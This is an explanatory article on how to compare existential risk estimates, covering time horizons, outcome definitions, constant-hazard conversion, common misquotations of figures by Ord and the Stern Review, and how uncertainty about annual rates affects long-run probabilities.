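# Comparing existential risk figures that use different time horizons and outcome definitions

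## What an existential risk figure has to specify

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Philosophers, natural scientists and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of such disasters, either for all causes together or for a single hazard such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an asteroid impact or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 of these estimates across 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. Anyone deciding which danger deserves money or attention first will want to compare the estimates.

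How two hazards compare can depend on the period and outcome each figure covers, even when nobody's beliefs about the hazards change. Suppose a reader compares the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years with an illustrative 1% chance of nuclear war each year. The AI figure is ten times as large, but it covers a century and the nuclear figure covers a year. A steady 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century, which makes nuclear war about six times as likely as the AI catastrophe. The outcomes also differ, because a nuclear war could well leave survivors able to rebuild. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe through nuclear war over the same hundred years at 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his AI figure. He could accept the 63% without contradiction if he thought that a century with nuclear war in it ends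 in existential catastrophe about one time in 630.

### The five parts

Before anyone can set one figure beside another, each needs a time horizon, an outcome, a condition, an attributed cause and a statistic.

The time horizon is the period that the probability covers, with its start and end dates. The probability can't be interpreted without it. "This century", written in 2020, may mean the 80 years to 2100 or the 100 years to 2120. Estimates from the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity is likely to last from where present-day people stand in its history, can cover very different periods. Beard and colleagues cite one version that gives a less than 2.5% chance that humanity dies out within 5,100 years, and another that gives a 20% chance that it dies out within the next century.

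The outcome is whatever has to happen for the prediction to come true. It causes most of the difficulty in comparing figures, and a separate section below covers the terms used to describe it.

A condition is something that the estimator takes as given. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show how much it can matter. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI brings about a disaster of this kind.) The two economists split the probability into four steps. Transformative AI, meaning AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within the period with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, they may still go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct, with probability p₄. So

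p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting every probability to 0.5 gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Someone with the same opinions who is asked for the risk if transformative AI arrives would set p₁ to 1 and report 37.5%.

Some estimates also depend on unstated conditions. Beard and colleagues generally read risk assessments as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people keep working to reduce the risk about as hard as they did when the estimate was made, and they suspect that this overstates the danger. Ord's estimates instead allow for the possibility that humanity starts to take the risks far more seriously, and Ord wrote that assuming business as usual would have made them substantially higher. Two people who agree about every hazard could therefore publish different totals if they make different assumptions about future efforts to reduce the risks.

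A risk figure has to specify which causes it covers. If an AI system helps a small group design a pathogen, the deaths could be counted under AI, pandemics or both. Ord's AI figure covers only "unaligned" AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with those of people. A forecaster asked the broader question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe may also count AI-designed weapons and wars that AI helped to start. Beard and colleagues review a nuclear estimate by Martin Hellman, who multiplied the probabilities of four events leading from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to war. His estimate excludes nuclear wars that begin in other ways.

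Finally, an existential risk figure has to specify its statistic, which may be one person's credence (degree of belief) or the median or mean of a group's answers. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers gave the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. A writer could correctly quote either the median answer, 5%, or the mean, 14.4%. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers, which raise the mean but not the median.

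The form of the question also matters. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, as a commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out. An institute employee replied that practised forecasters were probably less susceptible. That is probably true, but the effect could be much smaller among forecasters and still matter.

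Two risk figures can be identical but describe different outcomes over different periods. On the forecasting site Metaculus, two questions both stood at 2%. The question in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) covers extinction from any cause within five years of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). The other covers only population declines caused by AI that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100, so it includes outcomes in which a few thousand people survive.

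### The words for the outcome

Extinction is the death of all humans. Some forecasting questions also count a population below 5,000 as extinction, partly because nobody could verify the last death and partly because a group that small might not last. Unrecoverable collapse is a loss of civilisation that the survivors never reverse.

Existential catastrophe includes both, along with futures in which people live on under a permanently bad order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard academic form. Under his 2013 definition, which *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) adopts, existential risks threaten either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a severe and lasting loss of the good future that such life could have had. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". He does not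 list extinction separately, since it is one way of destroying that potential. Bostrom's reference to Earth-originating life allows for the possibility that worthwhile non-human successors might soften the loss. For most purposes the two definitions pick out the same events, and both depend on what happens afterwards. They exclude a plague that kills nine people in ten if full recovery follows, but include a bloodless seizure of power that nobody can ever undo.

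"Global catastrophe" has no agreed definition. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of 10% of the world's population. With some eight billion people alive, the two death tolls differ by a factor of about 80. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets only the lower threshold.

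Literal extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so nobody can coherently give it the higher probability. But if 4,000 survivors of a disaster went on to repopulate the world, the disaster would count as extinction under a question with a 5,000-person threshold, and not as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. Global catastrophe, when defined by death toll, does not include every existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship might kill too few people to qualify, and a slow decline through infertility could end in extinction without 10% of humanity ever dying in a short span of years.

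### Ord's table and the forecasting tournament

Two sets of estimates cover several hazards at once, so they appear in most comparisons of AI with other risks. One is a table in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He put the chance from all natural hazards combined, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, at 1 in 10,000, and the total from every cause at 1 in 6.

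These are one person's credences, and Ord hedged them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that readers should not take them as precise or completely objective, because they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. The hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war in the table is larger than the imprecision Ord allows for, but the threefold gap between AI and engineered pandemics is not.

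The other source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, chosen for their record on short-range questions, and 80 experts, most of them in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons or biology. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.) Participants worked in four stages, first forecasting alone and then arguing in teams. The organisers paid them for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons.

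The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. For AI, nuclear weapons and non-human causes, forecasters gave a probability of each outcome by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Because some of the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, the organisers kept questions about engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament and asked them once, in a survey afterwards. Forecasters therefore never debated and revised the biological figures as they did the others.

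An XPT figure is usually the median forecast of one group, so a citation should name the group. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times as high.

| | Ord | XPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 100 years, to about 2120 | From 2022 to 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | More than 10% of humans dead within five years; population below 5,000 |
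| Condition | None, but allows for greater efforts to reduce risk | None in the main questions |
| Cause (AI row) | Unaligned AI | AI |
| Statistic | One person's credence | Median of a group |

Ord and the XPT differ in every row. Hadshar warns that Ord's estimates "are not directly comparable" with the XPT's, and calls Ord's definition strictly broader. The case of 4,000 survivors above makes "strictly" a little too strong, but such cases are rare enough that the point holds. In the AI row, the XPT's question is broader in one respect, because it covers AI in general while Ord's estimate covers only unaligned AI. The gap between Ord's 1 in 10 and the superforecasters' 0.38% is real, but part of it comes from differences in the questions.

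The XPT has the clearer definitions of the two, but its forecasts are not necessarily more accurate. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not change either side's views much. The sample was also unusual. According to figures that commenters drew from the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

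The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which was released a month after participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions whose answers are now known and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Forecasters' accuracy on these early questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk.

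### How the parts fall off in quotation

Published work often drops these distinctions, sometimes within a few pages of stating them. Growiec and Prettner quote Ord's definition of existential risk in a footnote and explain that it includes futures in which humans survive in a drastically inferior state. Later they write that Ord puts "the probability of human extinction by 2100" at about one in six. Ord's figure was for existential catastrophe and covered the period to about 2120. The change in outcome matters more than the missing twenty years, because Ord's table has no separate entry for extinction and readers can't derive one from it. The error has little effect on the paper's main result, which concerns how much risk a society should tolerate, not how much it faces, but it misleads anyone who relies on the sentence for Ord's view.

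The same two authors list estimates of p(doom) from several well-known people, with the superforecasters' 0.38% in the same column. Their formula counts permanent disempowerment as doom, but the XPT had no question about it. They also list Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, at about 50%. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave roughly that probability that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and only about 20% to an AI takeover. The larger estimate covers more kinds of failure, and its ten-year horizon starts when powerful AI is built rather than on a fixed date.

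*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Metta, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces four of Ord's estimates with the correct hundred-year horizon, but presents them as the chances of each threat "actually causing human extinction". It also cites a survey of 738 AI experts, whose median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Two pages later, it reports this as a 5% chance that the AI field's success would cause human extinction, although extinction was only the survey's example of an extremely bad outcome.

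Journalists also substitute extinction for broader outcomes. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) uses "extinction" in its headline but Ord's term "existential catastrophe" in its opening paragraph. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation on Earth no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. Popular summaries now report this as a 50% chance that humans die out before 2100, although civilisation could collapse without humans going extinct.

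A few words are enough to state a risk figure accurately. *Critical review of The Precipice*, which sets out to criticize Ord's estimates, correctly describes his total as the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, with about ten percentage points of it from unaligned AI. The misquotations of Ord and Rees all present the probability of a broader outcome as the probability of extinction, which makes extinction look likelier than the person quoted said. Because these errors all run in the same direction, they don't cancel out when someone averages the literature.

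Some authors knowingly blur extinction risk and existential risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh, whose review concerns extinction, says that it discusses existential risk only where it bears on extinction and may use the two terms interchangeably. This makes two estimates in the passage on biological weapons look more comparable than they are. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judge the likelihood of full human extinction from an engineered agent to be "extremely low", and then that Ord estimates as high as 1 in 30. Part of the gap may reflect disagreement about pathogens, but Ord's figure also covers a pandemic that destroys civilisation without killing everyone.

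Restoring the original wording corrects a misquotation, but it doesn't help if the original never specified the outcome, which Beard and colleagues found is common. They define risk as the probability of a threat multiplied by its expected severity, and they review only methods for estimating the probability. That would be enough if every study fixed severity at extinction, but only some do. Others concern civilisational collapse or a global catastrophe, and others don't specifically consider severity but were included because they deal with scenarios that interest scholars of existential risk. In those cases, Beard and colleagues warn, the severity is still to be determined or at best imprecisely defined.

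For natural hazards, researchers can count craters and ash layers to estimate how often an event occurs without deciding what it would do to people. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Ord's estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre across hits the Earth in the coming century. Ord thinks humanity might survive even a ten-kilometre asteroid, so the chance of extinction from an impact must be lower than the chance of the impact itself. Researchers can't work out how much lower from the crater record.

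## Converting annual, by-2100 and per-century probabilities at a constant rate

Ord's 1 in 120,000 for a large asteroid impact covers a century. The XPT asked about the years up to 2030, 2050 and 2100, and other authors give annual probabilities. The usual way to put such figures on one time horizon is constant-hazard conversion, which assumes that the hazard rate never changes. The hazard rate is the chance of an event per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. The arithmetic is easy, but the assumption suits asteroids much better than it suits AI.

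### The formulas

Suppose that a disaster has a probability p of striking in any given year, provided it has not struck already. Humanity then gets through one year with probability 1 − p, through two years with probability (1 − p)², and through T years with probability (1 − p)^T. The cumulative probability, meaning the chance that the disaster strikes at least once within the T years, is whatever is left over:

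P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

Solving for p turns a cumulative probability back into an annual one:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 over a hundred years leaves a 5 in 6 chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The hundredth root of 5/6 is about 0.9982, so the annual probability is about 0.18%. A probability can also be converted directly from one horizon to another by raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe to the power of the new period divided by the old one. For example, a 10% risk over a century becomes 1 − 0.9^(50/100), or 5.1%, over fifty years.

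Risk analysts often treat time as continuous. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of escape falls to exp(−λT) after T years, which gives

P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT), and λ = −ln(1 − P)/T.

An annual probability of 1% corresponds to a constant hazard rate λ of 0.01005 per year, so for most published figures the two are interchangeable in practice.

Many people skip both and multiply the annual figure by the number of years. For small risks that is good enough.

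| Annual probability | Multiplied by 100 | Cumulative probability over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.995% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.35% | 35% | 29.6% |
| 1% | 100% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 200% | 86.7% |

Multiplying an annual probability by the number of years overstates the total risk because it counts the full risk for every year, including years after the disaster would already have happened. When the product is small, the relative error is about half the product. At 0.01% a year, the product over a century is 1%, so the error is about 0.5% of the correct answer, far less than anyone's uncertainty about the input. At 0.1% a year, the error is about 5%. At 1% a year, it is 58%, and the product is 100% even though the disaster has more than a one in three chance of not happening.

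For an event that can recur, multiplying the annual probability by the number of years gives the average number of events in that period. If the chance of nuclear war were a steady 1% each year, and the world always recovered enough to fight again, a century would contain one nuclear war on average. Some centuries would contain two or three, and about 37% would contain none.

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) applied the inverse formula to the XPT's forecasts of extinction by 2100, counting 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. Excluding forecasts of exactly zero, the median annual probability was 0.0129% for AI and 0.00128% for nuclear war. Michael Dickens, a reader, commented that annual extinction risk is harder to think about, and Grilo then added the total probabilities by 2100. Converting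 the two medians back gives 1% and 0.1%, which look like the round numbers forecasters entered.

The AI figure is ten times the nuclear one in either form, because constant-hazard conversion barely changes the ratio between two small risks over the same period, here 78 years. For large risks, multiplying the annual rate by the number of years greatly overstates the total probability. The most pessimistic XPT forecast of extinction from any cause converts to 4.04% a year. Multiplying that by 78 gives 315%, whereas the constant-hazard formula gives 96%.

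### Start dates

"By 2100" describes a shorter period every year. It covered 92 years in 2008 and covers about 74 now. With a constant rate equal to 10% per century, the chance of disaster by 2100 was 9.2% in 2008, and it is now

1 − 0.9^(74/100) = 7.5%.

The danger in any one year is the same in both cases. There are simply fewer years left in which it could happen.

Repeating an old by-2100 estimate without its date implies a higher annual risk, because fewer years remain. At the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference of 2008, participants in an informal survey gave a median 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. Spread over 92 years at a constant rate, that is 0.23% a year. At the same rate, the chance by 2100 is now 15.6%, so someone who still says 19% has raised the annual rate by about a quarter, perhaps unintentionally.

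This start-date drift deserves correcting, but it is a much smaller error than mistaking an annual figure for a century one. Moving from a full century to the 74 years left before 2100 reduces a 10% risk by a quarter. Reading 0.1% a year as 0.1% per century understates the risk by a factor of about 95, and the factor is closer to 100 for lower rates. Readers should therefore check a figure's unit before its start date.

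The correction for drift also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, treats extinction by asteroid as a yearly risk but notes that other risks are better tied to a one-time event, such as the creation of a particular AI system. Someone who expects nearly all the danger from AI to come from such an event has no reason to lower a by-2100 figure just because some years have passed without a catastrophe.

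Without an assumption about timing, a probability for one period can only set a limit on the probability for another. For example, the chance of a disaster within a century can't exceed the chance of the same disaster within five centuries that include it. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. If it is exactly 30%, a constant rate gives 6.9% for the first century. Without assuming a constant rate, the first-century risk could be anywhere from nearly zero, if all the danger falls late, to 30%, if it all falls early.

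### Eleven estimates on one scale

Aird (2020) built a database of published existential risk estimates. One copy of it adds columns that convert each estimate of total risk to an annual and a per-century probability. Besides the estimates from Ord, Leslie, Rees and the 2008 survey, it includes estimates from the philosopher Will MacAskill, forecasters on Metaculus, and Willard Wells and Fergus Simpson, who both gave annual figures.

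| Estimate | Outcome | As stated | Years | Annual | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation does not survive | 50% | 97 | 0.71% | 51.1% |
| Wells, 2009 | Extinction | 0.3–0.4% a year | 1 | 0.35% | 29.6% |
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction | 19% | 92 | 0.23% | 20.5% |
| Simpson, 2016 | Global catastrophe | 0.2% a year | 1 | 0.20% | 18.1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 17% | 100 | 0.19% | 17.0% |
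| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | At least 30% | 500 | 0.07% | 6.9% |
| MacAskill, 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | 1% | 80 | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Metaculus median, 2019 | No living humans | 1% | 80 | 0.01% | 1.25% |

Converting the estimates to a one-century horizon changes their order considerably. Wells's 0.35% moves from second-smallest to second-largest, and Leslie's 30% drops from second-largest to sixth. The ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest also falls, from 250 as stated (Rees's 50% against Simpson's 0.2%) to about 41.

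Some figures in the last two columns are more precise than the estimates behind them. Rees and Leslie gave lower bounds, which the spreadsheet converts to exact rates. For Metaculus, the spreadsheet uses the median forecast. The mean of the same forecasts was 8%, which would give 0.10% a year, about eight times the rate from the median.

Three estimates produce an error message instead of a number. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the chance of an existential disaster was probably at least 25%, but Aird's entry records no time horizon, which the conversion needs. A 25% chance would be 0.29% a year over one century, and 0.03% a year over a thousand years. The second error is easier to fix. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, put the risk of extinction "in the next century" at probably 3% or more. The entry has a question mark for the number of years, and replacing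 it with 100 gives 0.03% a year.

The third figure, 5%, comes from the physicist Richard Gott's doomsday argument. It includes both the chance that humanity dies out within 5,100 years and the chance that it lasts beyond 7.8 million years, so the whole 5% cannot be converted to an extinction rate over any time horizon.

Dickens used the database in 2020 to work out how quickly philanthropists should spend their money, since a higher annual risk of extinction weakens the case for saving. Dickens reported a median annual extinction probability of 0.13% and a mean of 0.20%, whereas the annualised copy gives 0.19% and 0.22% because it includes a slightly different selection of estimates. Dickens cited the 2008 survey separately and left it out of the calculation. Removing it from the table and adding Todd's 3% per century gives a median of 0.129% and a mean of 0.197%, which round to the figures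 Dickens reported. Dickens also mentioned treating two lower bounds as point estimates, which fits Leslie and Todd. The published rate almost certainly comes from the same database, though apparently from another copy of the spreadsheet.

Dickens gave a range for annual extinction risk with a top value of 0.26%. That value seems to come from converting the 2008 survey's 19% as if the period started in 2020. At a constant rate, 19% comes to 0.26% a year over the 80 years from 2020 to 2100, but 0.23% a year over the 92 years that respondents were asked about.

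Aird raised a more serious objection, that Dickens had averaged different outcomes and called the result extinction. Ord's and MacAskill's figures are for existential catastrophe, Rees's is for the end of present civilisation, and Simpson's is for global catastrophe. Only the other four of the eight estimates, from Leslie, Todd, Metaculus and Wells, are for extinction. Their mean is 0.12% a year and their median 0.05%, compared with Dickens's 0.20% and 0.13%. Rees's estimate alone makes up 45% of the sum of all eight.

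Aird accepted that the broader outcome might be the right one for Dickens's purpose. A permanent collapse could make savings as useless as extinction would. But in that case the four extinction figures are too low, because they leave out such collapses, and the average still mixes different outcomes. Annualising made this harder to notice, because percentages per year listed in one column look like estimates of the same quantity. It can also lead readers to average the rates and convert the average back to a century, which gives the wrong result when the rate is uncertain.

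### How 0.1% a year became a forecast

The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. It used this figure in its discount rate, the percentage by which a model marks down benefits for each year that they lie in the future. The Review rejected valuing people less merely because they are born later, but it discounted future benefits because there might be no later people. The assumption also kept the sum of all future benefits finite. Aird deliberately left this well-known figure out of the database, with a note that it "was not actually meant as an estimate".

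Economists still discount the future because of extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that the risk of human extinction is an indispensable part of the discount rate, whereas having children can partly or fully offset individual mortality. A model therefore needs some number for extinction risk, but using a number in a model is not evidence that anyone has measured the risk.

The number reached the public ten years later through Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by members of two Oxford groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. The report's text said that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. A full-page quotation called this an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction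 event than in a car crash. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), written as an email to a journalist that May, gives the fullest account of what happened.

Robinson Meyer's article in The Atlantic of 29 April 2016 centered on a comparison between a 0.1% annual chance of extinction and a 1 in 9,395 (about 0.01%) annual chance of dying in a car crash. Both figures are annual, so the arithmetic was sound, and on these numbers extinction was about nine times as likely.

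In *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die in an Extinction Event*, published in Fortune, Geier (2016) correctly converted 0.1% a year to 9.5% per century. He called the result "annualized", although annualizing means converting to a yearly figure. He then compared it with a 1 in 120 lifetime chance of dying on the road, which he gave as 1.2% instead of 0.83%.

The comparison also uses different periods, a century for extinction and a lifetime for death on the road. A lifetime road risk of 1 in 120, at 1 in 9,395 a year, implies a life of about 78 years. Over 78 years the extinction risk would be 7.5%, again about nine times the road risk. Using a century for extinction raises the ratio to more than eleven, though Geier's error over the road deaths had the opposite effect. These problems are minor compared with the fact that nobody had estimated the 0.1% annual extinction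 risk.

Articles that repeated the figure attributed it to different sources. *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a post by HughPickens.com, attributed the 0.1% to the Global Challenges Foundation, which published the report, and described it as the risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* attributed it to "scientists", who had supposedly suggested 0.1% and perhaps as much as 0.2%.

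A critic on Tumblr traced the number back to the Stern Review and pointed out that it was a modelling assumption. The Global Priorities Project published a notice of errata accepting the criticism and linking to it. According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the critic and the project agreed on how the distortion had happened but disagreed about how far it was deliberate. The Atlantic rewrote its text and added a correction, but the correction gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" per year, which is ten times the right figure of 0.001.

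Something similar had happened in 2004, when an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic through a computer model and got a range of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News organisations reported that range as the agency's prediction for bird flu. Even after the errata, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay about how far to discount the future, described the Stern Review as having "estimated" the probability.

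Comparisons with everyday dangers can also mix units that a time conversion alone can't reconcile. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* puts the chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth at about 1 in 5,000 per century and calls this higher than most people's chance of being in a plane crash, about 1 in 5 million per flight. A flight isn't a length of time, so the comparison depends on how often someone flies. At ten flights a year, the two risks are equal. The same passage correctly calls the asteroid risk about 1,000 times a supposed 1 in 10 million chance of extinction in fifty years, since halving the century figure gives about 1 in 10,000 for the same period.

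### The limit set by 200,000 years of survival

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2016 report, later helped produce a much better-founded annual figure. In 2019, he, Ord and Michael Bonsall asked how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has already lasted at least 200,000 years. A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for natural hazards. Exposure to asteroids, for example, is a state risk, one that accrues for as long as a condition lasts, and nothing suggests that asteroids have recently become more frequent.

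The argument uses the continuous formula to infer limits on the annual rate of natural extinction from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. If the annual chance of extinction had always been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been exp(−200,000/14,000), or less than one in a million. With an annual chance of 1 in 87,000, it would have been about 10%. The three authors concluded that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. These figures are upper bounds, not best estimates, because they are based on how unlikely humanity's survival would have been at each rate.

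Over a century, the two ceilings on natural extinction risk are 0.71% and 0.11%. Ord's figure for all natural hazards, 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) per century, is well below both. Over the 78 years covered by the XPT, the ceilings are 0.56% and 0.09%. The superforecasters' figure for AI is 0.38%, so only the tighter ceiling is low enough to show that this figure exceeds natural extinction risk.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects to how others have used this reasoning. For simplicity, he uses a different formula, which estimates the probability per period of a failure that has never occurred in n periods as 1/(3n). For humanity's 200,000-year history, it gives about 2 in a million per year, or 0.2% per millennium. For nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years when he wrote, it gives about 0.4% per year, which would be 35% over a century.

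When a record is short, such formulas mainly reflect its length. In the second result, nuclear weapons come out thousands of times as dangerous as nature mainly because they are new. The same reasoning would give a harmless year-old invention a 33% chance of ending humanity within the next year. Baum says only that deep history does not constrain human-made risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly says that anything able to cause extinction must be either very improbable, judging by the historical record, or unprecedented.

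Estimates of extinction risk based on humanity's survival so far are also too low, because nobody would be alive to count the years if humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall tried several adjustments for this bias and found that they made little difference. Baum leaves open whether they are right.

He objects mainly to the assumption of a constant rate. He accepts that the hazards have probably stayed much the same over human history, because it would be an odd coincidence if they had intensified just as civilisation appeared. But the population exposed to them has changed. A solar storm strong enough to destroy power grids would have done little harm to people without electricity, but it could do great harm to a society that uses electricity to pump its water and move its food. The harm from a natural hazard depends partly on how people live, and nearly all of the 200,000-year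 record comes from people who lived in small groups without cities or global trade.

Baum adds that extinction is not the only outcome that matters. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and the present global version is far younger. Applying his formula to 10,000 years without a permanent worldwide collapse gives 0.33% per century, twenty times the 0.017% it gives for extinction based on 200,000 years of human survival. Even the higher estimate depends on ancient farming societies being a fair guide to modern ones.

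How worrying this is depends on whether survivors would rebuild. Bostrom and Ord think they very probably would, while Baum and others were less hopeful in earlier work. If recovery is likely, most natural collapses would not be existential catastrophes, and Ord's low figure could still be right.

The objection is much stronger against a low estimate of collapse risk than against a low ceiling on extinction risk. The ceiling would be too low only if modern humanity were easier to wipe out completely than its ancestors were. Dependence on fragile systems makes us more vulnerable, but we are also eight billion people spread over every continent, with some ability to deflect asteroids or build refuges. A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year therefore remains a reasonable ceiling on the risk of extinction from natural causes, but not on the risk that a natural disaster causes civilisation to collapse.

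## Converting when the annual rate is itself uncertain

Constant-hazard conversion requires an annual rate, which nobody knows for most human-made risks. A forecaster who gives nuclear war a 1% chance next year usually has a range of possible rates in mind, some well below 1% and some above, and 1% is their average. The range doesn't affect a one-year forecast, but it matters a good deal over a century, because compounding the average as if it were a known rate gives too high a probability.

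Suppose the annual chance of war never changes and is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, so that the average is 1%. The chance of a century without war is 90.5% (0.999^100) at the lower rate and 14.7% at the higher one. The average of the two is 52.6%, so the chance of war within the century is about 47%, whereas compounding the average rate of 1% gives 63%.

The answers differ because each peaceful year is evidence for the lower rate. After a peaceful century, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the lower rate at 90.5/(90.5 + 14.7), or 86%, and the expected rate falls to about 0.35%.

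| Years without war so far | Probability that the rate is 0.1% | Chance of war in the next year | Chance of war within that many years, judged at the start | Same, if the rate were known to be 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00% | – | – |
| 25 | 61% | 0.80% | 20% | 22% |
| 50 | 71% | 0.62% | 33% | 39% |
| 100 | 86% | 0.35% | 47% | 63% |

The danger itself stays the same throughout the table. Only the forecaster's estimate of it falls.

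Converting a century figure into an annual one also introduces an error, because it tends to understate the risk in the near future. Annualising the 47%, for example, gives about 0.64%, below the 1% that the same forecaster would give for next year. A century figure may itself be too high if the forecaster compounded an annual guess, since that method doesn't allow for uncertainty about the rate. A forecaster who thought about the whole century may already have allowed for it. Published figures rarely come with enough information to tell which method was used.

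### Why the error runs in one direction

The general result is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The chance of escaping for T years, (1 − p)^T, is convex in the annual probability p whenever T is more than one. Writing E for an average over the possible rates,

E[(1 − p)^T] ≥ (1 − E[p])^T.

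The left side is the forecaster's actual probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, and the right side is the probability obtained by compounding the average annual rate. The two are equal only if the period is a single year or the forecaster is certain of the rate. Otherwise, compounding the average rate overstates the long-run risk.

Over two periods, the gap is exactly the variance of the rate. *Hazard and Survival*, a statistics tutorial, illustrates this with coins. A fair coin lands heads twice in a row 25% of the time. A coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails by 60 to 40 lands heads twice in a row 26% of the time.

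The gap can be small. In the tutorial's main example, a tumour has an average 2% chance of turning malignant each year, with half of patients facing 1% and half facing 3%. Accounting for the two groups lowers the chance of malignancy within 20 years only from 33% to 32%. Over 100 years, it would lower the chance from 87% to 79%. Longer periods and wider disagreement about the rate both increase the error, and existential risk forecasts usually involve both.

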